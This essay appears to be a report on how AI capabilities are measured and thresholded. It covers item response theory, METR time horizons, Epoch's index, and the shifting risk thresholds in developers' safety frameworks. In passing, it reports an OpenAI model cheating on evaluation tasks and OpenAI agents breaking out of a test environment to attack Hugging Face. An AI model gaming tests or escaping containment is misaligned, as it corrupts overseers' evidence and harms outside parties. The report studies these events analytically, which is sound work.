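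That backtest uses item response theory as its measure, and other researchers use the theory to make predictions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested 65 models on 109,564 questions. They fitted a version of item response theory with several abilities on 55 of the models, then asked each of the other ten only 16 questions. Their predictions for 112 tasks the new models had never attempted were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

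That is good evidence that ability scores carry over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that they carry over to new models, because Krumdick and colleagues chose the ten models at random, so most had close contemporaries among the 55. They also left reasoning models out of the main analysis, though a preliminary check suggested the results would apply to them.

Sixty-five test-takers is a small sample by the standards of human testing. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard estimation tools come from human exams, whereas AI data have fewer test-takers and far more items, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. The reliability of the estimates depends on how many models there are and how their abilities are distributed.

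At best, when the abilities of n test-takers are already known and each has an even chance of solving an item, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 2/√n. That is 0.06 with 1,000 students and 0.25 with 65 models. The coding scale in the saturation backtest is based on about two dozen models and 258 tasks, so the standard error for one task is at least 0.4. For comparison, the best coding model of early 2026 scored 0.8 above the best of late 2025. Errors in task difficulty partly cancel when a model attempts hundreds of tasks, but they matter more when an evaluator uses only a handful.

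Many AI studies also estimate how sharply each item separates strong from weak test-takers. The chance of success becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where a is the item's steepness. (Psychometricians call it the item's discrimination, which isn't the same as the discrimination of a risk score.) The estimate of θ then gives more weight to steep items. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates.

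Suppose a test has four tasks of difficulty 0, two with a steepness of 2 and two with a steepness of 0.5. Model A solves only the two steep tasks, and model B solves only the other two. Both score 50%, but the most likely ability θ is 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B. This gap is reasonable if the steepness values are right, but if they were estimated from two dozen models, some of it may be noise.

The problem gets worse when evaluators pick the steepest items to make a short test. With thousands of items and few models, some items will look steep by luck, and the evaluator will pick those. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports predicting performance on eight safety benchmarks from 1 to 3% of the questions. Its scale was fitted on 192 models and more than 5,000 questions, which is more data than most have. A short test of this kind still needs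 to be checked on models that weren't used to choose its questions.

Early evidence suggested that such shortcuts do worst near the frontier. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ranked 70 models with a method based on item response theory and compared the result with the ranking from full benchmarks. Pairs of models swapped places relatively more often among the better performers. Some extra swaps are to be expected because good models have similar scores, but people most want to know the order of those models.

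Krumdick and colleagues note that the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, contains thousands of models, most of them adapted from a small set of base models. An analyst can learn much less about the next base model from a thousand variants of ten base models than from a thousand separate base models.

### A hidden ability that may only be size

A precise scale can still measure the wrong thing. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compares two ways to estimate hidden abilities from benchmark results and finds a fault in each.

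Social scientists use latent factor models to look for a few hidden properties that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If children aged 4 to 14 took tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and sprinting, one factor, age, would explain most of the results. Larger AI models likewise do better at nearly everything, and Kearns argues that the main factor in their results is often a stand-in for model size.

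Computer scientists start from scaling laws, which predict performance from model size and training. The version that Kearns examines compresses benchmark scores into a few "capabilities" and uses these to predict results on other tasks. It doesn't account for measurement error, so flaws in the benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys, end up in the capabilities. The capabilities also fit the benchmarks they came from too closely and are hard to interpret. The main capability is again largely a proxy for model size.

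His own model combines the latent factor and scaling-law approaches. In it, an AI system's size influences its hidden capabilities, and those capabilities produce its scores, with some error. Fitted to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, the model explained the data more simply than the latent factor model and predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach.

Those held-out results test whether the capabilities carry over to new benchmarks, but they don't show how well the model would work for a new type of system. The thesis suggests how a score could fail there. As long as developers improve AI systems mainly by making them bigger, a factor that measures size will predict ability very well. It will stop doing so when the improvement comes from something else, and researchers couldn't use the old data to tell it apart from a true measure of ability.

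### Training compute as a score

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

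Compute has advantages as an indicator. Developers know it before a model is finished, and it isn't affected by whether the model has seen the test questions. For years it also tracked ability closely, because developers improved their models largely by scaling up training.

Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and ability. DeepSeek made its R1 model by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, so the two share much of their training compute. In the saturation backtest, V3 had an estimated mathematics ability of −0.73, and the May 2025 version of R1 had 0.76. Given that gap, R1 would have about an 82% chance of solving a task that V3 had an even chance of solving. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which measures of training compute don't include.

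Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company had put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable. Training compute therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, and adjusting the threshold can't fix that.

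Both models were probably above 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption would cover both. Ranking models in the wrong order doesn't affect which ones are covered if they are all well above the threshold. Errors matter near the threshold, and what 10^25 FLOP indicates about a model there changes for two reasons. Better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so more capable models can stay below the threshold. Training runs also keep growing. In the data that Kearns plots, the compute used to train language models has increased about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. At that pace, a run that only the largest developers can attempt will be a hundredth the size of the largest run less than two and a half years later.

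The Act allows for some of this. A developer whose model is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can argue that it doesn't have high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Compute then works as a first filter for deciding which models get a closer look. The filter can be fairly crude as long as somebody checks the models on both sides of it, but a model just below the threshold gets checked only if the Commission has another reason to look.

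## What happens when an AI capability measure or threshold is redefined?

Redefining a measure can change an AI model's score while the model itself stays the same. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 289 minutes on its old set of tasks and 320 minutes on its new one. In March 2026, a correction by METR cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon fell to 256 minutes, below the original 289. Developers also rewrite their capability thresholds, so a model can cross one without any change in what it can do.

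### From tasks to hours

The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled human takes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates it from 228 software tasks. Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get enough valid attempts, so it uses an expert's figure. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR fits a curve to each system's results:

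ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a human t minutes. A higher α means a more able system, and β is how much the log odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose β is 0.6 and a system has a horizon of four hours. It then has a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If its log odds rise by one unit on every task, its chance of completing a four-hour task rises from 50% to 73%, and its horizon rises from four hours to almost 13. A moderate change in the success rate therefore produces a large change in the horizon.

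That helps explain METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on the tasks. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. With β at 0.6, the lowest estimate implies a 50% chance of success on an 11-hour task, and the highest implies a 94% chance on the same task. The longest tasks in the suite take humans about 30 hours, so the two higher estimates are extrapolations. METR doesn't regard any of the three as robust.

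Someone has to decide whether a cheating run counts as a success, much as the prison service had to decide how to count missed appointments, and the behaviour is the same either way. A user who wants to know whether the model can do software work would probably count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model will do to reach a goal might want to know about the cheating most of all, but time horizons don't show it separately.

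### When ten times longer is a small step

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems. They used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that within that range, tasks that take humans longer are on average barely harder for AI.

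Equal multiples of the time horizon therefore don't represent equal gains. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For example, if difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time only a tenth as fast in the flat stretch as elsewhere, an improvement that would lengthen the horizon by 26% elsewhere would lengthen it tenfold in the flat stretch.

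Nguyen and Fithian compared their two new models with a version of METR's method by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. Both new models did better on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and most individual systems had too little data to show a clear difference. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the reanalysis barely affects the estimates for recent models. It is a reason to read the early part of METR's chart differently, but Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

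They also found that METR's published horizons follow their own estimates of ability almost perfectly once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996). Their estimates of the time horizon itself follow METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of AI systems' ability at these tasks, even where "minutes of human work" is a poor description of what it measures.

The repeated attempts contain less information than their number suggests. A system's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent, so another attempt usually repeats the earlier result. Adding new tasks gives more information, but they may not follow the old curve. If METR or another evaluator builds tasks that take humans weeks, difficulty could flatten again or rise steeply, and a formula that assumes a straight line won't show either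 change.

Applying the measure to other kinds of work is even riskier. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which human time correlated little with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a separate study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A person's time may also mean something different in those tasks, since spending an hour watching a video is different from spending an hour debugging.

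### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't depend on human time. It combines results from many benchmarks, including ones that no single model has taken in full. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

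C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and s is the benchmark's steepness. The researchers estimated these values together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Old and new models can share a scale because some benchmarks link them, much as anchor items link two exams.

Estimating everything together means that new results can change old capability scores. Suppose a model scores 30% on a benchmark with s = 2. The formula puts its capability 0.42 below the benchmark's difficulty. If the first estimate of that difficulty is 3.0, the model's estimated capability is 2.58. Results from stronger models later lower the estimated difficulty to 2.8. The first model's estimated capability then falls to 2.38, although its benchmark score is still 30%.

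The model's other benchmarks reduce the effect of the change on its overall capability estimate. With four benchmarks of equal weight, the estimate would fall by about 0.05. That could still reverse the order of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were at 2.51 and 2.47 in the published estimates, if the revision affected only o3. Estimates for models tested on the same benchmark will tend to rise or fall together, so reversals are most likely between models with few benchmarks in common.

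Downward revisions of this kind are likely for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet. When nearly every score is close to zero, it is hard to estimate how capable a model must be to score 50%.

Two editions of the index can also disagree because its scale is set by convention. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale if the values of s shrink to match. The researchers therefore had to choose a scale, and they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an s of 1. If new data change how WinoGrande relates to the other benchmarks, every other number can change too. Epoch's public index uses a different scale and continuously updated data, so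 its figures are safest to compare within one edition.

The choice of benchmarks also affects what the index measures. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Adding more coding tests would probably raise Claude models' scores relative to Gemini models'. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic calculated a score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview on its own version of the index. Anthropic used different benchmarks from Epoch's, so the same score may not mean the same thing on both versions, even though they share a name.

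### Ability, help and added harm

After measuring a model, a developer compares the evidence with a written threshold. The wording can refer to what the model can do, how much it helps a person, or how much harm it adds. Anterola and colleagues quote the relevant passages from three companies side by side. The table classifies the versions they compared: OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025, and Anthropic's from February and April 2026.

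| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability to automate attacks or the discovery and use of security flaws | Help to novices beyond what tools from 2021 offered (High); help to experts, or ability to complete the work alone (Critical) | Value as a research assistant (High); superhuman research ability or an observed speed-up (Critical) |
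| Anthropic | No threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training (lower); to expert-backed teams (upper) | Doubled rate of progress, plausibly due to automation |
| Google DeepMind | Help that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds harm at severe scale | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

An ability threshold is the easiest to test, since the evaluator can give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. A threshold for added harm, meaning harm beyond what attackers could do without the model, is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the attackers, their existing tools and the defences against them. If a free model with the same abilities appears next year, the first model's added harm may fall to almost nothing, although its abilities haven't changed.

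A fixed baseline prevents this particular shift. Google DeepMind compares its cyber threshold with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares its biological threshold with the tools available in 2021. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), however, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect its model better than the competitor did.

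The absence of a threshold can matter as much as its wording. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described dangerous cyber abilities but left the exact threshold undecided, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic had none. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be chance, but both models clearly had some of the ability, and only OpenAI's policy required a response to it.

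OpenAI's Critical level for automated research includes a fivefold speed-up compared with 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Anterola and colleagues argue that the two can be equivalent if "several months" means three. Three months at five times the normal speed yield 15 months of progress, or 12 more than usual, and a year at double speed also yields 12 extra months. But a steady doubling would not meet OpenAI's fivefold condition, however long it lasted.

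One proposal sets a common threshold of five times the past trend for at least three months, measured on the Epoch index, and insists on a baseline from a fixed period. Suppose the speed of progress doubles every year. After three years, progress is eight times as fast as the original trend, well over the threshold. If the company instead re-estimates the baseline each year from the year before, progress is always twice as fast as the baseline and never reaches the threshold. Anthropic used 2018 to 2024 as its reference period in versions up to 3.0. Version 3.2 refers instead to the progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This baseline isolates the effect of AI better, but nobody can observe it, so two careful evaluators could estimate it differently from the same data.

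### One model, two versions of the rules

Two versions of OpenAI's framework allow a direct comparison over time. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories (cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) and four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical). The 2025 version has three main categories and two levels, High and Critical. The table applies both versions to five invented models, each with only the ability described.

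| What the model can do | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
| Enable someone with no training to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Help an expert create a new but weak biological threat | High | Below High |
| Survive and copy itself outside the developer's control | Critical | No level |
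| Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest | Critical | Not covered |

The revision made the framework stricter in one of these cases and looser in the other four. These examples only cover points where the wording changed, so the count doesn't fairly represent the whole revision. Because the changes go in both directions, it is wrong to say in general that the 2025 thresholds are higher or that they are lower.

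The consequences of a level changed too. In 2023 OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and promised to deploy only models that scored Medium or below afterwards. In 2025 it began to apply High to the model's underlying capability, which it tests on a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI can now release a High model if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated High under the 2025 rules may therefore already have millions of users.

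The cyber wording became important in 2026, when OpenAI assessed its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold because it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. That description fits the 2025 wording, but it doesn't establish that Astra could do this "across all software projects", as the 2023 version required. Astra might still have qualified under the 2023 version through a second criterion, the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal, which is the same in both versions.

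### What "below the threshold" is worth

A claim that a model is below a threshold is definite only if it specifies the version of the threshold and the evidence behind the claim. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an extreme case, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It also acknowledged that, on a literal reading of the threshold, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on such weapons. It rejected that reading because it didn't match the risks the policy addressed, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but an outsider with only the policy and the test results would have concluded that the model crossed the threshold.

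Later versions can also leave more to the developer's judgement. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named the evaluations that would indicate a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.2 instead calls for a compelling argument that the model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. At OpenAI, test results inform the decision, but an internal advisory group weighs all the evidence. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, so "Below High" means OpenAI did not find or infer High capability with the methods it had at the time.

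Developers also mean different things when they say a model is above a threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that it met the definition, and Anthropic made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4. Counting the models above each threshold by year would mix models that developers found to be dangerous with models they could not show to be safe. The count could rise because models became more capable, developers became more cautious, or the thresholds were reworded.

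The most reliable way to compare models across versions of a definition is to compare their underlying results. If two models attempted the same attack simulation with the same tools and compute budget, their success rates remain comparable however the developer later classifies the models. An old classification loses most of its value when the developer changes the definition without publishing enough detail for others to apply the new one.

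### Why developers rewrite, and what critics want kept

In 2023 OpenAI called its levels speculative and said it would refine them. In 2025 it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It separated AI self-improvement from a model's ability to copy itself, saying that the two pose different risks and need different tests. It also removed persuasion, which didn't fit its new criteria for severe harm, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigned that risk to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

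These are reasonable grounds for changing a measure. A level that affects no decision adds work, and a category that combines two unrelated abilities is hard to score. The 2023 requirement to exploit flaws in all software was also a poor warning threshold, because a model could do enormous damage long before meeting it.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by the case for dropping persuasion. He accepted that many of the remedies lie with society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk. His objection to dropping the lower levels is more relevant to comparing models. He conceded that every new model would be at least Low and every decent one at least Medium, but argued that the levels had given people a scale for thinking about different models. Without them, a model that is nearly High gets the same label as one that can barely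 write a program.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as not much of a commitment and points out that it contains almost nothing about the evaluations. That omission seems the more serious problem, because readers who have the test results can manage without a Medium label, but a stable label is little use if the tests behind it can change unannounced. Anterola and colleagues worry that when nobody outside can compare or audit thresholds, a company with weaker ones can claim much the same safety as its rivals, which puts pressure on the rivals to weaken theirs too.

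One proposal would set a shared minimum standard that outsiders can check. For cyber risk, any model that completes a simulated 32-step attack even once, within a limit of 100 million tokens, would trigger stronger safeguards, and companies could still set stricter rules. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold. The proposal makes comparison much easier, but it judges a broad risk by one simulation, and a single success among many attempts is a sensitive trigger. A developer that ran 100 attempts would be more likely to record a crossing than one that ran ten, so the rule would also have to fix the number of attempts.

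OpenAI announced another revision of its safety framework in August 2026, a month after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that signals from the company's coming models called for an approach that went beyond the current framework and covered training as well as deployment. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. When it announced this revision, it had been unable for eleven days to rule out that Astra had reached that level.

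Under the framework, OpenAI had also promised to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did pause some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 3 September, two days after classifying GPT-6 Astra as Critical, OpenAI released the model with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened. Such a release is compatible with the 2025 rules if the safeguards are good enough, but the Critical label alone no longer indicates whether a developer has stopped work on a model, restricted it or put it on general sale.

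Critical is also the highest level, so the scale can't distinguish between models that reach it, just as a benchmark can't rank the leading models once they all score 100%. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that OpenAI had given a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber too, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI released Astra broadly but offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers.

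OpenAI has also begun to rely on other decisions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to its regulatory obligations, sets out risk tiers for harmful manipulation, a category similar to the persuasion category the company had dropped. One model can now be rated on two OpenAI scales that have different categories and are meant for different readers.

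## Does a higher capability score mean more harm?

Harm from AI misuse depends on attackers and defenders as well as on what a model can do, so risk analysts put a model's capability score inside a larger calculation. For one kind of attack over one year,

E[H] = N × P × h

where E[H] is the expected harm, N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. The harm due to AI is the result with AI minus the result without it.

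Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 6%, the expected harm rises by 44% to $14.4 million. But if defenders use similar AI to fix their weaknesses and only 3% of the 1,200 attempts succeed, the expected harm is $7.2 million, which is less than before AI, even though the attackers' model has the same capability score in both cases.

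Most attacks also take several steps, so P is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones worked. With four steps at 90%, 50%, 90% and 10%, P is about 4%. An AI model that made the first three steps certain would raise P only to 10%, even if it scored 100% on every test of those steps.

### From hacking puzzles to a probability

Benchmarks rarely measure P directly, so someone has to estimate it from benchmark scores. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to do this. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk.

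The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It lists the time the fastest human team needed for each puzzle, which is a good guide to how hard the puzzle is for AI models. In the researchers' scenario, a crime group uses a targeted email to get into a large American company's systems, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group makes and deploys working malware, assuming that the email had worked and the group had free use of the AI.

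The researchers gave the experts a starting figure of 25% for the chance of success without AI, which came from professional forecasters. They then presented five Cybench tasks that took humans from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the chance of success if that were the hardest task the AI could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task, including a short discussion and time to revise their answers.

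The estimates were 30–35% for the leading models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

Those ranges come from very few people. Of the twenty invited experts, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded responses from two who had misunderstood what was asked. The published estimates for the harder tasks come from five people in two discussion groups. On a task that took the fastest human team about four hours, the three people in one group settled on 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two in the other both settled on 33%. The first group expected AI to add about 33 percentage points, and the second expected it to add 8.

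One group of experts reasoned that many crime groups have limited skills, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other group thought that competition puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get the best results from an AI. As Murray and colleagues recognise, building more puzzles wouldn't settle this, because the two groups disagreed about what solving puzzles shows about crime.

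The discussions may have widened the gap between the two groups' estimates. On the four-hour task, one member of the first group began at 40%, not far from the other group's 32% and 35%, and moved to 55% after hearing colleagues. If the five experts had been grouped differently, their final estimates might have been closer together. The order of the tasks may also have raised the estimates, since some experts felt inclined to go higher each time. But the five experts' average estimate was almost the same for a 42-minute task (36%) as for a 123-minute one (35%). One of them thought the longer task was more tedious than creative.

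Anterola and colleagues report that the best models solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, so the condition for the 40–65% estimate has more or less been met. If the experts were right, a crime group with free use of such a model is now roughly twice as likely to produce working malware as one without AI. Checking this would require counting failed attempts as well as successful ones, and criminals don't report their failures. Cybench is also nearly saturated, so the conversion from score to probability would give most newer models the same result.

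### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI's researchers published a fuller method in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps of the attack, and the damage per success.
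3. Estimate every factor without AI.
4. Choose a relevant benchmark for each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change as AI solves harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

In the last step, each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range for every factor. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the yearly harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly harm. The distribution can be very wide because errors multiply. If the estimates of attempts, success and damage were each wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight.

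*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm, and an AI that could solve all the chosen benchmark tasks would increase it significantly further. However, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized business. To cover all nine, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different cybersecurity experts. A human specialist then checked for implausible values.

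In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing each step were within 6% of the nine human experts' estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. No record of actual attacks shows which was closer, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

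The researchers tested the baseline estimates, which are those without AI, in one small experiment. They falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that a knowledgeable person can spot a bad baseline, but it doesn't test the harder judgement of how much a benchmark result should change the baseline.

An advantage of an explicit number over a phrase such as "significant help" is that it can be shown to be wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, they know the calculation needs fixing.

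### A threshold in dollars

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues used the same formula to look for thresholds that all AI companies could share. For cyberattacks they filled in every term, though many of the values are their own assumptions. They put the yearly harm from cybercrime without AI at $500 billion, based on an outside estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year.

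The researchers multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access and lower if the developer restricts who can use the model. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The researchers chose the exposure factors themselves. They treat the 1.5% figure as a target for auditors because nobody has shown that vetting customers and monitoring their use reduces exposure by nearly that much.

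The calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where the researchers believe defenders already use AI heavily. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of that 73%, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

That breakdown also weakens the link between the capability score and harm. The researchers prefer to measure capability with a simulated 32-step attack, which tests skilled intrusion, but by their own figures skilled attackers account for only about 27% of the added harm. A model could fail the simulation every time and still write convincing fraudulent emails, and a model that got much better at the simulation might not make fraud any easier.

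Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed threshold by the appearance in 2026 of the first models to complete the whole simulation, not by the dollar figures. The harm formula gives a reason to care about that change, but it didn't determine where they put the threshold.

Loss records are too rough to confirm the estimate. An extra $67.9 billion is small compared with the uncertainty about the $500 billion baseline, and victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. An annual survey with a consistent method could detect smaller changes than this uncertainty suggests, but analysts would still have to separate AI's effect from other changes.

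The researchers could not fill in the formula for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attempt, and the harm per success is hypothetical. The lack of attacks limits how high past risk could have been, but it is little evidence of how much risk a new model adds. Existing tests also cover knowledge and planning much better than physical work. In the four-step example above, that would be like having good tests for the 90% and 50% steps but none for the 10% step, which limits the whole attempt's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence needed to set a biological threshold but do not propose one that a company could apply now.

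### What novices achieved in a laboratory

A randomised trial can measure part of P by watching people try. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Neither group had a teacher or a written protocol.

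Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The rate ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. On this result alone, AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

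Benchmark results for the same models suggested a larger effect. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. In figures collected by Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, which participants could use throughout the study, scored about 35% on a virology test, compared with about 22% for human experts. Someone who read that score as a measure of practical help could have expected novices with AI to work like experts, but almost none did.

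Nobody had converted the benchmark scores into a completion rate, so the trial can't refute a specific prediction from them. The closest substitute is a survey in which specialists and experienced forecasters expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. A 27% rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were 4. The predicted ratio between the two rates, 2.25, is still inside the trial's confidence interval. The forecasters therefore clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but the trial doesn't show whether they overestimated how much AI helps.

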